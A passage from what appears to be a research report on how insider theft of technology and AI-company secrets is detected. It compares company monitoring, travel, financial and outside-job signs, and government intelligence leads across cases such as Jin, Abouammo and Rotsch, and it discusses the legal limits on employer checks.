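| Linwei Ding, Google | Google's alert about an upload in December 2023 | A year of earlier uploads | Not shown |
| Conference room, OpenAI | A recorder found in a search | A suspect, now charged | Not shown |
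| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | His resignation and a supervisor's doubts | Confirmation: downloads and missing hardware | Not shown |
| Former Google engineers, Iran | Google's alert in 2023, according to prosecutors | Cut off one engineer's access | Not shown |
| Former employees, TSMC | Routine monitoring | Suspects for prosecutors | Not shown |

Company monitoring supplied the first lead in four of these six cases, if the OpenAI sweep was routine. That share doesn't measure how often monitoring works, because the table includes only cases whose records describe it. As the last column shows, no one has established in any of the six that a state asked for the material. One reason may be that company records can show that a file moved but are poor evidence of who wanted it. Another may be that an insider with a handler is more careful than an engineer building his own start-up, and so sets off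 fewer alarms. These cases can't show which reason matters more.

### What the checks could not record

Authorised access is the most common gap in monitoring. In Collins and colleagues' study, most of the insiders whose methods were known had accounts on the firm's systems, and many were allowed to open the files they took. The access logs of such people look like those of employees doing their jobs. A company can't ban engineers from reading their own designs, but it can reduce the number of people who may open a file and look for changes in their habits.

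Volume rules compare an employee's activity today with a normal day, so they can miss someone who takes a little every week from the start, because the theft becomes part of what is normal. Chen had allegedly been storing Apple's material since the month he joined, which left no clean period for comparison. It may help to add up what has gone to each private destination over a year, with no daily threshold. Ding's uploads would have looked much larger in a yearly total, provided the software had recognised the copies as Google's.

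Monitoring file transfers won't catch someone who photographs documents. RANE says that spies did this with miniature cameras in the Cold War, and that many government offices now make visitors and staff leave their phones at the door. A company could ban phones in a few rooms with its most valuable designs, but probably not across a whole campus, and not at all for people working from home. It can put the viewer's name faintly across each page, which may deter him and will identify him if the photograph turns up. It can also check how fast people open pages. Someone who opens 60 in ten minutes isn't studying them and may be photographing them, though he could also be searching for a diagram.

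Speech is the hardest to monitor. According to the complaint, people in OpenAI's conference room discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, none of which has to be written in a file. The main defence is to search for hidden recorders, but this protects only the rooms that staff search, and it doesn't stop an insider who is invited to the meeting and needs no recorder. Even when a company finds a recorder, it has trouble measuring the loss. OpenAI could check its logs for copied source code, but to learn what the recorder had picked up, it would have had to decrypt the contents or ask everyone who had used the room what they had discussed.

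## Did travel, money and outside jobs give insiders away?

An insider who never sets off an alert at work may still meet a handler, receive a payment or hold an undeclared post. These things happen outside the company, so file logs don't record them. Investigators describe such signs in many cases, but they usually find them while searching someone they already suspect. In one of the cases below, a chance check on a traveller clearly came before any suspicion.

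### The stop at O'Hare

On 28 February 2007 a US customs officer stopped Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola software engineer, as she boarded a flight from Chicago to Beijing. Judge Castillo found in *United States v. Hanjuan Jin* that the officer was checking departing passengers at random. The officer asked how much money she was carrying, because travellers must declare anything over $10,000. Jin said $10,000 and then $11,000. He found $31,252, and she said her husband must have put the extra $20,000 in her bag. Officers then found Motorola papers marked confidential, a laptop, storage devices, and Chinese documents about military communications.

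Jin had worked on iDEN, Motorola's mobile phone system, since 1998. In 2005, against Motorola's policy, she also took a job with another telecommunications firm, Lemko, which sent her to Beijing. There she came into contact with Sun Kaisens, a company that develops technology for the Chinese military. She spent most of 2006 on medical leave with meningitis and wrote to Sun Kaisens about a job. While she was in China that winter, one of its managers gave her military project documents to review.

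She booked her one-way ticket on 22 February and asked Motorola for her job back the next day. Her year of leave had just run out and the company was about to end her employment, but its personnel department agreed to take her back. She returned on Monday 26 February. That day and the next, she opened hundreds of documents, few of them related to the project she was supposed to read up on, and saved thousands of files to her own drive. Cameras recorded her leaving after midnight with two large shopping bags. On the Tuesday she e-mailed her manager to volunteer for a layoff, then came back at ten that night for more material.

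Nobody at Motorola is known to have reacted to the downloads. The manager was surprised by the e-mail and tried to call her, but he didn't alert security. A company that reviews the files of people who resign could do the same for people who return from a long absence, at least for a few weeks.

The random check was the first lead, so the case belongs under travel. The ticket and the cash did not prompt the stop. Jin could lawfully have taken all the money out of the country if she had declared it, and an honest answer might have ended the conversation. The word "random" deserves some suspicion, since officers sometimes use a routine search to protect a tip. But after interviewing Jin for four or five hours, the FBI let her go home, and customs officials arranged for her to take the same flight the next day. Agents who had been waiting for her would probably have arrested her or kept her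 away from the airport. (Officers stopped her again the next day, and she agreed to a search of her house.)

The judge convicted Jin in February 2012 of three counts of trade-secret theft, acquitted her of three counts of economic espionage, and sentenced her to four years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Suburban Chicago Woman Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets from Motorola* (2012) puts the number of documents she took at more than 1,000. On appeal she argued that she had not intended to give anyone an economic benefit, but the court was not persuaded, according to LexisNexis (2014). Judge Posner wrote the opinion, *United States v. Jin* (2013). A link to the state was not shown. Sun Kaisens worked for the military, but the trial judge's findings of fact do not include a request from any state body for Motorola's files.

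### Other luggage, other trips

Among their 29 cases, Collins and colleagues count two insiders who held one-way tickets and were caught after airport searches. Jin is almost certainly one of these two rather than a third case, because a 2009 edition of the study describes an unnamed engineer with the same history of medical leave, second jobs and undeclared cash.

The same edition also describes an airport search of the chemist who resigned soon after a trip abroad. Officers with a search warrant took a USB drive from his luggage as he was leaving the country. It held formulas for products he had never worked on. The company had already found the hidden file on his laptop, so the search provided further evidence rather than the first lead.

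Travel can be a sign of spying. Among the Americans who began espionage-related offences after 1990, Herbig found that meetings in person made up 57% of the known methods of passing information, and that 31% of the known locations were abroad. But engineers often travel, and those with parents abroad visit them. If 2,000 employees of a firm go abroad in a year and one meets a handler, a list of travellers contains only one useful name.

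Ping Li's trips to China would have been hard to pick out even from a complete record of his flights, because they looked like family visits. Li, an engineer who worked for the telephone company Verizon for more than 20 years, according to his lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to act as an agent of China. He admitted working at the direction of Ministry of State Security officers from at least 2012, so his link to the state is proven. NTD's *Florida Telecom Worker Charged With Spying for Beijing on Falun Gong* reports that prosecutors listed five trips to China to meet an officer. *Ex-Verizon Engineer Gets 4-Year Prison Sentence for Spying on Falun Gong* (Fu, 2024) reports that the contact was a school friend who had joined the ministry, and that Li saw him when he visited his family.

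Most of what Li sent concerned dissidents and members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, but some of it concerned his employers. In 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Telecommunications and Information Technology Worker Sentenced*, an officer asked about the branch offices Verizon had opened in China, and Li answered within three weeks. In 2022 he sent cybersecurity training material and details of his next employer on the day the officer asked for them. His lawyer told the court that the information was easy to find online, and prosecutors replied that it was still valuable. Li received four years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

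How the FBI found Li is not public. When agents arrested him in July 2024, he first said his friend only wanted advice about the stock market, according to Gizmodo's *Florida Man Who Spied on Verizon for China Gets 4 Years*. He admitted more when they showed him his e-mails. The agents evidently had the e-mails before the arrest, but something else may have drawn their attention to him long before they obtained them.

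### Why extra money rarely shows

Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, is the classic example of unexplained wealth. He bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a government salary of about $70,000. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the CIA's inquiry into his finances moved slowly, and Ames had said the money came from his wife's family. In 1992 investigators, who were already looking for a traitor among a limited number of officers, matched his bank deposits to the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The match linked the money to those meetings, which the deposits alone could not have done.

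Ames was unusual. Herbig could establish what 50 of the 67 offenders who began after 1990 were paid. Four received between $1,000 and $10,000, nine between $10,000 and $100,000, and three more than that. The other 34 received nothing. Across all the periods she studied, about half of the unpaid offenders were caught before they could deliver anything, and about a quarter acted from ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for money.

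Herbig also lists the detection methods that public sources mention. Surveillance (36%) and tips (22%) have been mentioned most often since 1990, though she warns that much is missing and that the data reveal little about trends. She groups financial analysis under "other" methods and describes it as analysis of a person already under suspicion, which is also how investigators used it with Ames.

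The payments are small compared with a well-paid engineer's income. The consultant in Collins and colleagues' study received over $150,000 in more than five years, or at most about $30,000 a year if the total was close to $150,000. Jin earned $87,136 in 2005, so $30,000 would have raised her income by about a third. It would add 7.5% to the income of an engineer who earns $400,000 in salary and shares. A moderate fall in the share price could cancel that out, and a new car would not stand out at work.

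Li is an extreme case of the same difficulty. Fu reports that Li had a net worth of around $5.5 million, including 12 rental properties, and passive income of over $30,000 a month. A foreign payment of $150,000 would have equalled about five months of that income. But his lawyer said he took no payment. The favour on record is that ministry officers looked after his mother in China at his request, which would not have appeared in bank records.

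Banks see more of a person's finances than employers do, but their reports may come too late. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Jin's husband withdrew exactly $10,000, so his withdrawal fell just short of the rule. Jin's own withdrawal of $20,000 had to be reported, but banks have about two weeks to file, and her plane left the next day.

### Jobs on the side

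All ten thefts in the 2009 edition of Collins and colleagues' study involved outside work. Four served a company that the insiders were founding. In the other six, the insider had accepted a job with a foreign competitor before leaving. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers selected thefts that benefited a foreign organisation, and an insider usually has some tie to the organisation he is helping. Still, it suggests that an employer who knew of every outside tie would have had a reason to look into all ten cases.

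Employers seldom learn of the ties in time. One researcher in the study signed with a competitor two months before he left, but told his employer only a few weeks before his planned departure. Over those two months he downloaded more than ten times as many documents as the next-heaviest user. The company investigated the downloads only after he said he was leaving. Jin's Lemko job began almost two years before the airport stop, and Lemko introduced her to Sun Kaisens. Motorola could have asked her about outside work each year, although she might have lied, as she did to customs.

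Some outside ties are public. Many countries publish the names of company directors, and Britain's register is free to search. China's register lists shareholders and legal representatives, while some US state registers do not name a company's owners. Patents name inventors, and conference programmes name speakers. Google already had an alert about Linwei Ding when it learned of his start-up from his appearance in Beijing.

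A register helps only if the insider uses his own name. Two of the founders in the 2009 study removed their names from their company's incorporation papers and website registration, and used aliases with outsiders. An employer searching the register for either man would have found nothing and might have felt reassured.

Talent-programme contracts are even harder to detect. Chinese institutions once published the names of many people they had selected, but they became much more discreet after American investigators took an interest in 2018. The employee and the sponsor keep the contract to themselves, though a university announcement or a new affiliation on a scientific paper sometimes reveals the tie. Even then, an employer who learns of a tie like Xiaoqing Zheng's to a talent programme knows only that the employee has a second loyalty to explain, not whether he has taken a file.

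| Sign | Who holds the record | What an employer can learn alone |
|---|---|---|
| Private trip | Border agencies, airlines | Trips that staff declare; log-ins from abroad |
| Cash carried abroad | Customs, if the traveller declares it or officers search | Nothing |
| Payments and savings | Banks, tax authorities | Nothing, apart from debts in a credit report |
| Second job | The other employer, tax authorities | What staff declare or post online |
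| Own company | Company registers | Directors' names, where the register lists them |
| Talent-programme contract | The sponsor and the employee | Occasional announcements and affiliations |

The most reliable records are those held by border agencies, banks and tax authorities, which generally may not share them with an employer. A bank that reports a suspicious payment to the US Treasury is not allowed to tell even the customer. Governments can combine these records, but they usually need another lead before they look up a particular person.

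### Xiaoxing Xi and Anming Hu

Two American professors suffered serious harm because of signs that turned out to be weak evidence. Neither worked for a technology firm or was an insider as this report uses the term.

Armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, at his home in May 2015. Prosecutors accused him of sending colleagues in China the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films that belonged to an American company. He faced up to 80 years in prison. Scientists who knew the technology, including one of the heater's inventors, then explained that the drawings in his e-mails, which investigators had misunderstood, showed a different device. Prosecutors dropped the case that September.

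The case against Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, began with an outside job. An FBI agent testified that he opened it in 2018 after machine-translated Chinese-language material he had found online suggested a tie to a talent programme. Agents followed Hu and his son, a student, for nearly two years and found no evidence of spying. Prosecutors instead charged Hu with hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA, which had funded some of his research. Congress restricts NASA from working with China. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had meant to cheat NASA, which got the research it paid for. The university, which had dismissed Hu, later gave him his job back.

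Hu's case belonged to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. (Xi was arrested before it began.) In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a database of the initiative's prosecutions, built partly from the department's own list. It contained 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but this understates the prosecutors' success in cases that reached a verdict, because many defendants were abroad or awaiting trial. The small number of economic espionage charges is harder to explain, because the programme's stated purpose was to stop the theft of trade secrets.

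The wider effect is hard to measure. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in PNAS in 2023 that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more willing to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even if they were half as large, the harm would be serious for a country that depends on these researchers.

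### The argument over watching such signs

Officials argue that they cannot wait for proof of theft. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. An undeclared foreign post is a conflict of interest even if nothing has been stolen, and it often comes before a theft, as in Jin's case. Matthew Olsen, who headed the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in 2022. He defended the motives behind it but said that grouping cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias, and he set a higher bar for charging academics over undisclosed ties.

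Critics reply that Wray was counting investigations, which are based on suspicion, not proof of guilt, and that the signs are common among honest people from one community. A scientist born in China is likely to have relatives, former classmates and job offers there, so investigators who start from such ties will mostly find people like Hu.

An invented example shows why undeclared foreign ties are weak evidence on their own but can still help narrow a search. Suppose a firm has 10,000 engineers, ten of them recruited insiders. Eight of the insiders have an undeclared foreign tie, and so do 300 honest engineers who forgot a form or feared the reaction. A search for such ties produces 308 names, fewer than 3% of them insiders. Accusing everyone on the list would harm 300 honest engineers, but the firm could quietly compare the names with its file logs. If half of the insiders and 2% of the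 honest engineers on the list have also copied files in an unusual way, the list shrinks to four insiders and six others.

A security office can work through that list, but it would miss six of the ten insiders. The calculation assumes that honest engineers with foreign ties are no more likely than anyone else to copy files in unusual ways. It also assumes that the office does no more than a quiet check until it has both signs. In Hu's case, the FBI had one sign, found no second one, and prosecuted him for the first.

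### What an employer may lawfully check

American civil rights law forbids employers with 15 or more staff to treat people worse because of their national origin. It makes an exception for jobs that require a government security clearance, which few commercial engineers hold. A company may ask everyone with access to its designs about outside posts, but it may not ask only those born in China. A rule about trips to one country is also risky, because it will mainly affect staff with family there. A rule that nobody takes a work laptop abroad without asking is safer.

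Export law complicates this because a company may need a licence before it shows certain technology to a foreign citizen, and so has to ask about citizenship. It must ask about citizenship separately from checking the right to work. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had combined the two processes.

An employer can legally buy a credit report on an employee from an outside agency, but needs his written permission and must show him the report before acting against him because of it. California bars most employers from using credit reports but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover many AI engineers. Credit reports would still be a poor tool for detecting insiders. They list debts and late payments, which may reveal a motive, but they don't show income, savings or foreign accounts, so Li's would probably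 have looked excellent.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops private employers from requiring or even requesting lie-detector tests in most circumstances, so an ordinary firm can't routinely test everyone with access to valuable files. A company investigating a specific loss may ask an employee to take a test if he had access to the missing property and the company has reasonable grounds to suspect him. He can refuse, and the company can't dismiss him for refusing unless it has other evidence. The government may test some contractors' staff in national security work.

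Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for every check and must tell staff what it collects. Consent is seldom a valid basis, because employees can't freely say no to their boss. Most firms rely instead on a "legitimate interest", which they have to weigh against the employee's privacy. Data on ethnic origin or political opinions have stronger protection, and a file on who has relatives in which country comes close to recording ethnic origin. National law can add further limits. In Germany, a works council, which the staff elect, has to agree before the company installs software that can monitor behaviour.

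Secret general monitoring is especially hard to defend. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The court held that the Romanian judges should have asked whether he had been told about the monitoring in advance and whether a milder method would have been enough. An employer in Europe can ask an engineer to declare a second job, and can look up the engineer's name in a company register if it has told staff about these checks.

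## Which insiders were exposed by intelligence that only governments held?

Border agencies, banks and tax authorities hold records about the employee. An intelligence agency can also find him by spying on the foreign service that recruited him. If officers in Moscow are reading a California company's documents, a source in their building may know years before the company does. In the cases below, there is no public sign that an employer suspected the insider before a government did.

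### How a source in a foreign service leads to an employee

A defector leaves his intelligence service for good and brings what he remembers or managed to carry out, while an agent in place stays in his job and reports to the other side. The agent can answer follow-up questions, but any arrest based on his reports may expose him. Agencies also intercept messages between a service and its officers, and they follow officers they have already identified, often diplomats, to see whom they meet. An ally can supply any of these leads, and may pass on the conclusion without the evidence.

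Few such leads include a name, because services use code names for their sources even in their own files. An agent in place can more often describe what a source delivered, such as a report on a particular missile that arrived in the spring. Investigators can then find out who had that report. Each further document or detail, such as the date of a trip, shortens the list. Investigators may therefore be able to identify the insider from the company's records, even though the company could not have started the search itself. But if 300 people received the document, all 300 are suspects, and investigators may not dare to ask the firm for the list in case the insider hears about it.

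### Vetrov's papers and an engineer in Munich

Vladimir Vetrov worked in Moscow for the KGB directorate that collected Western technology. In spring 1981 he began giving its papers to France, and by early 1982 he had passed on about 4,000 documents. The Soviet authorities arrested him in February 1982 for a stabbing, and only later discovered his spying, for which they executed him. Gus Weiss, who worked on the material at the White House, later wrote in the CIA's journal that the material identified more than 200 technology collectors posted to the West and gave over 100 leads to people they had recruited.

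One of the leads pointed to Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, the West German company that helped build the Tornado fighter. Manfred Rotsch, who ran a planning department there, had moved from East Germany in the 1950s and spied for the KGB for many years. His link to the KGB is proven. Police arrested him in 1984, and a court sentenced him to eight and a half years in 1986. He went back to East Germany in an exchange the next year.

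At least two years passed between Vetrov's last delivery and the arrest in Munich. Some of that delay may have been deliberate, because an arrest while Vetrov still worked at the KGB could have led it to check who had seen Rotsch's file. France waited until April 1983 to expel 47 Soviet officials. The employer has no say in such a delay and may not know about it. The intelligence agency has to weigh the firm's losses against its source's life and whatever else he might deliver.

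### The secretary behind James Harper

James Harper, a Californian electronics engineer, sold Polish intelligence documents about the defence of Minuteman nuclear missiles for roughly $250,000. He got them through his girlfriend, Ruby Schuler, whom he later married. She was an executive secretary at Systems Control, a defence contractor in Palo Alto, and had access to its safe. The Poles shared the documents with the Soviet Union.

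A source inside Polish intelligence gave the FBI the information that exposed Harper. In 1981 he had anonymously approached the CIA through a lawyer to ask for immunity, which may have helped to confirm his identity. Agents arrested him in October 1983, a few months after Schuler died, and he pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

The state link is proven, but the lead identified Harper, the go-between, because he was the one who travelled to meet the Poles. His name would have meant little to a security office checking its own staff, but the FBI could find out whom he lived with and where she worked.

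### From Chi Mak's house to Dongfan Chung

The FBI began investigating Chi Mak in 2004, for reasons that are unclear from the public record. Mak was an engineer at Power Paragon, a Californian firm that made electrical equipment for the US Navy, and worked on a quieter propulsion system for warships. Agents listened to his calls, hid a camera in his house and searched his rubbish, where they found torn-up lists, in Chinese, of naval technologies to collect. In October 2005 agents arrested his brother at Los Angeles airport, on his way to China with an encrypted disk of Power Paragon's material. A jury convicted Mak in 2007 of crimes that included acting as an unregistered agent of China, and he received more than 24 years in prison.

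By then, searches of Mak's house had led to Chung, the former Rockwell and Boeing engineer with more than 250,000 pages at home. Agents found Chung's name among Mak's contacts, along with a 1987 letter to Chung from a Chinese aviation official. Boeing had taken Chung back as a contractor the year after he retired, and he was still working there in 2006. The firm had no obvious reason to investigate a 70-year-old doing a familiar job. The letter would have been reason enough for the FBI, since agents found it in the home of a man awaiting trial over naval technology.

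One lead of this kind can produce others, as happened after agents read Yanjun Xu's files. Power Paragon could have searched Mak's office computer, but the link to Chung was in Mak's home.

### The warning to Twitter

Saudi Arabia's recruitment at Twitter started with ordinary customer service. Ahmad Abouammo joined the company in 2013 to look after influential users in the Middle East. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for Saudi visitors and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Binasaker soon asked Abouammo to help get the prince's account verified. That December, in London, Binasaker gave him a luxury watch and discussed an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

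According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), Abouammo then repeatedly used an internal tool to look up the account's confidential details, including its e-mail address and phone number, and in February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name.

Abouammo could look up one user at a time, but Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running, could access data on far more. According to the FBI complaint described in BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter*, he pulled data on more than 6,000 users within six months, including 33 people about whom Saudi Arabia had sent Twitter emergency requests for data.

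Twitter had a list of accounts that a government wanted to know about and a record of who had opened them. Comparing the two could have identified any engineer who opened many of those accounts without handling any of the requests, which would have been grounds for questioning. There is no sign that anyone made the comparison, though it would have taken little effort and required no intelligence source.

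The first lead came from intelligence officials, who told Twitter's executives in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had been cultivating Alzabarah. The warning caught the executives off guard, according to Mediaite's *Stunning NYT Report Reveals Saudi Troll Farm, Suspected Saudi ‘Mole’ at Twitter*, which quotes the New York Times's 2018 account. Abouammo had left the company in May, and the warning concerned only Alzabarah, as far as is publicly known.

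On 2 December managers confronted Alzabarah, took his laptop and put him on leave. That evening a friend drove him around while he phoned Binasaker and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles. The friend heard him tell Binasaker "I think they know and I need to leave", according to Courthouse News' *Defense calls feds' case against accused Saudi spy full of holes*. The next morning Alzabarah flew out with his wife and daughter.

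Hull, the FBI agent in the GE Aviation case, complains that companies confront or fire people as soon as they get a name. Twitter did almost exactly that with Alzabarah, whom the FBI already had under surveillance. *Ex-Twitter Worker's Co-defendant Slipped FBI, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2022) reports trial testimony that he evaded the surveillance and took an Uber to the airport. It isn't clear whether Twitter and the FBI had agreed on when to question him. If they hadn't, the warning was incomplete, because a company that learns a name also needs to know whether investigators want it to wait.

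Twitter's forensic review found no evidence that Alzabarah had given the data to anyone. The company's logs could record what he opened, but the FBI had to search his private accounts to find notes in which he tracked particular users' locations. Prosecutors charged him in 2019 but have not been able to bring him to trial, so his link to a state remains an allegation.

Twitter then kept the affair quiet. A former executive told BuzzFeed News that the general counsel had said never to talk about it. In February 2016 Twitter told a Saudi dissident in Canada that a "bug" had exposed his details. Former staff said nobody had trained them to expect approaches from governments. Secrecy may have protected the investigation, but it also kept other employees from recognising similar offers. Twitter later said it had changed its training and tightened access to data.

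### How the second man came to light, and where his case stands

The FBI slowly reached Abouammo through its inquiry into Alzabarah. In August 2016 it obtained a warrant to search for evidence against him, but Judge Edward Chen later threw out the results. He explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Abouammo’s Motion* (2021) that the application described Abouammo's contacts with Binasaker and others but did not allege that he had opened any account improperly. By 2018 the FBI could add evidence, which Twitter had held since early 2015, that Abouammo had repeatedly viewed the critic's account soon after the London meeting. Chen upheld the second warrant.

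The same order mentions another employee, an Irish citizen, whom Twitter had questioned about opening user accounts. He had a legitimate business reason, and the company promoted him in 2016. He had also been in touch with Abouammo, so contact with a suspect was weak evidence of guilt.

Agents visited Abouammo in October 2018, on the day The New York Times published its story, which would have alerted him anyway. He claimed that a payment from Binasaker was for consulting, went upstairs to find the invoice, and created one while the agents waited.

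A San Francisco jury convicted him on six counts in 2022 and acquitted him on five, and Judge Chen sentenced him to 42 months. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence. He left prison in June 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction for the fake invoice, because he had made it in Seattle and prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco. The ruling did not affect the other counts, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

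Five convictions against Abouammo stand, including the one for acting as an agent of a foreign government. He had argued that Binasaker held no official post, but the appeals court found that this did not matter because the evidence that Abouammo had agreed to work under Saudi direction was "sufficient, if not overwhelming".

### Russian officers and their contacts

One way to find an insider is to follow a known intelligence officer. In February 2019 Swedish security police arrested a consultant in a Stockholm restaurant as he met a Russian diplomat, whom they regarded as an intelligence officer. The consultant had worked for Volvo Cars and the truck maker Scania. A Gothenburg court convicted him of espionage in 2021 and sentenced him to three years in prison, so the state link is proven. The police evidently knew about the meeting in advance. They may have noticed the consultant because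 they were following the Russian, though this isn't clear from public accounts. Neither company is reported to have raised the alarm.

The Dutch government described a larger operation in December 2020. Its domestic intelligence service, the AIVD, had found a Russian intelligence officer under diplomatic cover who was building a network of sources in the Dutch high-tech sector, including people with knowledge of semiconductors and artificial intelligence. He had paid some of them. The Netherlands expelled him and a colleague who supported him, and the AIVD alerted the sources' employers so that they could protect themselves. Russia called the accusations unfounded. No trial of the sources is publicly known, so their link to Russian intelligence remains an allegation, and a count of court cases would miss the network.

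In a separate Dutch case, a Rotterdam court in July 2025 sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML, the maker of chip-printing machines, to three years in prison. He had sent chip companies' files to a contact in Russia, in breach of sanctions. He admitted sharing files but denied wrongdoing. It's unclear what first led investigators to him. The conviction doesn't establish that the Russian state asked for the files, so that link is best treated as alleged.

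| Insider | Source of the first lead | What the employer had | State link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manfred Rotsch, MBB | KGB papers that Vetrov gave to France | No known suspicion | Proven |
| Ruby Schuler, Systems Control | A source in Polish intelligence, who exposed Harper | No known suspicion | Proven |
| Chi Mak, Power Paragon | An FBI inquiry of undisclosed origin | No known suspicion | Proven |
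| Dongfan Chung, Boeing | Searches of Mak's house | No known suspicion | Proven |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | A warning from intelligence officials | Logs of the accounts he opened | Alleged |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | The FBI's inquiry into Alzabarah | Logs of the accounts he opened | Proven |
| Consultant, Volvo Cars and Scania | Probably surveillance of a Russian officer | No known suspicion | Proven |
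| Engineer, ASML | Not public | No reliable account | Alleged |

Most of these links are proven, whereas nobody had established one in any of the cases found through company monitoring. This is partly because agencies that watch a foreign service find only the people who deal with it. A firm that hears nothing from its government may have no spies, or it may have thieves who are of no interest to any government.

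### When a government knows and the firm may not

Recent reports about Nvidia, whose chips train most leading AI models, raise the possibility that a warning never came, though they remain allegations. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, October 2026) reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia's chips, and she knew Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (Barnes, Mickle and colleagues, November 2026) described a memo that cited intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to collect information on him.

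The sources in both articles are anonymous, and the intelligence is classified. Prosecutors have announced no charges against her, and China denies the claims. Nvidia denies wrongdoing and says that customers like Megaspeed get ordinary business information, not trade secrets. Even if the officials are right, she was not an insider, because she worked for a customer. Her alleged method was to get close to someone who did have access.

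How the government handled the intelligence matters more for other firms. According to Swan and colleagues' sources, President Trump learned of the findings about a year before the article and chose not to act, and Jensen Huang never got a defensive briefing, a warning that American agencies sometimes give to people whom a foreign service is targeting. Nvidia said it was confident that the government "would let us know" if it considered anyone a threat to American industry, but that confidence was misplaced if the reports are accurate.

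A government can have good reasons not to warn a company. The same sources said the surveillance was continuing, and a warned executive might have behaved differently or told the wrong person. They also gave a political reason, that Trump did not want to disrupt chip sales or trade talks with China. A company that hears nothing can't tell which kind of reason applies.

### What reaches American firms

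US intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn a person if they learn that someone plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap that person. The directive that created this duty does not cover the theft of designs. Officials therefore decide whether warning a company about a recruited employee is worth the risk to their source.

General advice is easier to get. FBI field offices have staff who work with companies and give talks and briefings on request. Public bulletins, such as the Five Eyes warning of June 2026, describe how recruiters work. This material can help employees recognise a recruitment attempt, but it doesn't identify anyone at the firm.

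Defence contractors with access to classified information get more help from the government. They must run an insider-threat programme and report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which can compare reports from many firms. If a recruiter writes to engineers at five companies, an agency that sees all five messages may notice a threat that each company would miss. These rules may cover an AI developer's classified contracts, but they don't automatically cover the researchers who build its commercial models.

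The White House has created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, but so far there is no public evidence that it has exposed an insider. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrest of the OpenAI engineer in October 2026, Clayton said the case showed why the Force was so important, and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, called protecting American work on superintelligence one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. But OpenAI's own staff had found the recorder, and neither official described a lead that the government had supplied or any service that the Force would offer to companies. The Force may yet give AI developers a place to send reports and receive warnings.

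### How many people are looking

Giving counterintelligence priority also requires staff. NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (October 2026) reports that counterintelligence squads in many of the FBI's 56 field offices have only 50% to 60% of their posts filled. Several offices have half as many squads as before. NPR's five anonymous sources said that no order from Patel had caused this. Field offices had moved staff and assigned new agents to violent crime and immigration, as the leadership wanted, and experienced agents had left or lost their jobs.

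The FBI called the report false. Its spokesperson said the bureau "maintains a robust counterintelligence operation" and had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people. Patel told Congress the FBI under him had arrested more spies from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea than ever before, but NPR could not verify this.

The two sides are counting different things. The task forces include people from partner agencies and from state and local police, so they can grow while FBI squads shrink. Arrests can also rise, because a case that ends this year may have begun five years ago. NPR's sources may be unhappy with the leadership for other reasons, but other reporting gives some support to the general trend they describe. The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* cites bureau data obtained by Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, according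 to which Patel reassigned nearly a quarter of all agents to immigration enforcement. Former agents told the magazine that specialists on China, Russia and Iran now rotated through immigration cases.

Vacancies particularly affect this channel because surveillance takes many people. A week has 168 hours, so having one person watch a suspect around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each. Keeping a team of five on the street at all times takes 21. (The FBI has surveillance specialists outside the squads, so the squads don't do all of this work.) An office with half its posts filled may still follow a suspect it has already identified, but it will have less time for vague leads that might reveal a new one. Harper's case began with such a lead. Analysts do much of the work on these leads, and NPR's sources said that losing analysts had made it harder to open investigations.

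The House Intelligence Committee has approved a bill that would put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of counterintelligence. Supporters say the bill would bring all the government's tools together and still let the FBI run its own investigations. Frank Montoya Jr., a retired FBI agent who once ran counterintelligence for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, fears the result would be a domestic spy agency with less transparency. For companies, the practical risk is that they may not know whom to call during a reorganisation.

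### Britain and the Netherlands

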